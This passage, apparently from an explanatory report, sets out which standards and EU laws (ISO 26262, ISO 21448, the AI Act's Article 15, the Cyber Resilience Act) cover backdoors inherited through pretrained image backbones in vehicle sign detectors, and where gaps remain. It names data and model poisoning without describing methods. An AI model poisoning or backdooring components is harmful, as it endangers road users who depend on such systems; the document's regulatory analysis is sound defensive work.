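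Two older standards also apply to this kind of software. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (2026) explains that ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and calls for coding guidelines and systematic testing, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but misjudge the road. It also notes that production software for automated vehicles often starts from research code. A supplier that builds on such code may have to write documentation that the original researchers didn't.

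OpenSSF Model Signing, SLSA and the formats for AI bills of materials are voluntary too. A carmaker could require all of them in its contract with the camera supplier without any change in the law.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its Article 15 addresses inherited backdoors more directly than the vehicle rules do. Where appropriate, high-risk AI systems need measures against the manipulation of training data ("data poisoning") and of pre-trained components ("model poisoning").

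Article 15 does not apply directly to AI in type-approved vehicles. The Act lists vehicle approval law in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in products covered by that section. Articles 107 and 109 instead amend the EU's two main vehicle regulations. They require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts further rules on AI safety components under those regulations. Until it adopts such rules, Article 15 places no direct duty on a carmaker to protect a sign detector against model poisoning.

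An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay makes little difference to carmakers because those duties apply to them only through vehicle law.

The publisher of an ordinary image backbone also has few duties under the Act. Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, but under the Commission's 2025 guidelines they mainly cover large models that generate text, speech, images or video. A network that only turns images into features would normally fall outside these rules.

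The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require bills of materials for many digital products from December 2027. It excludes vehicles covered by the General Safety Regulation, so it does not require a carmaker to list the backbone in its sign detector.
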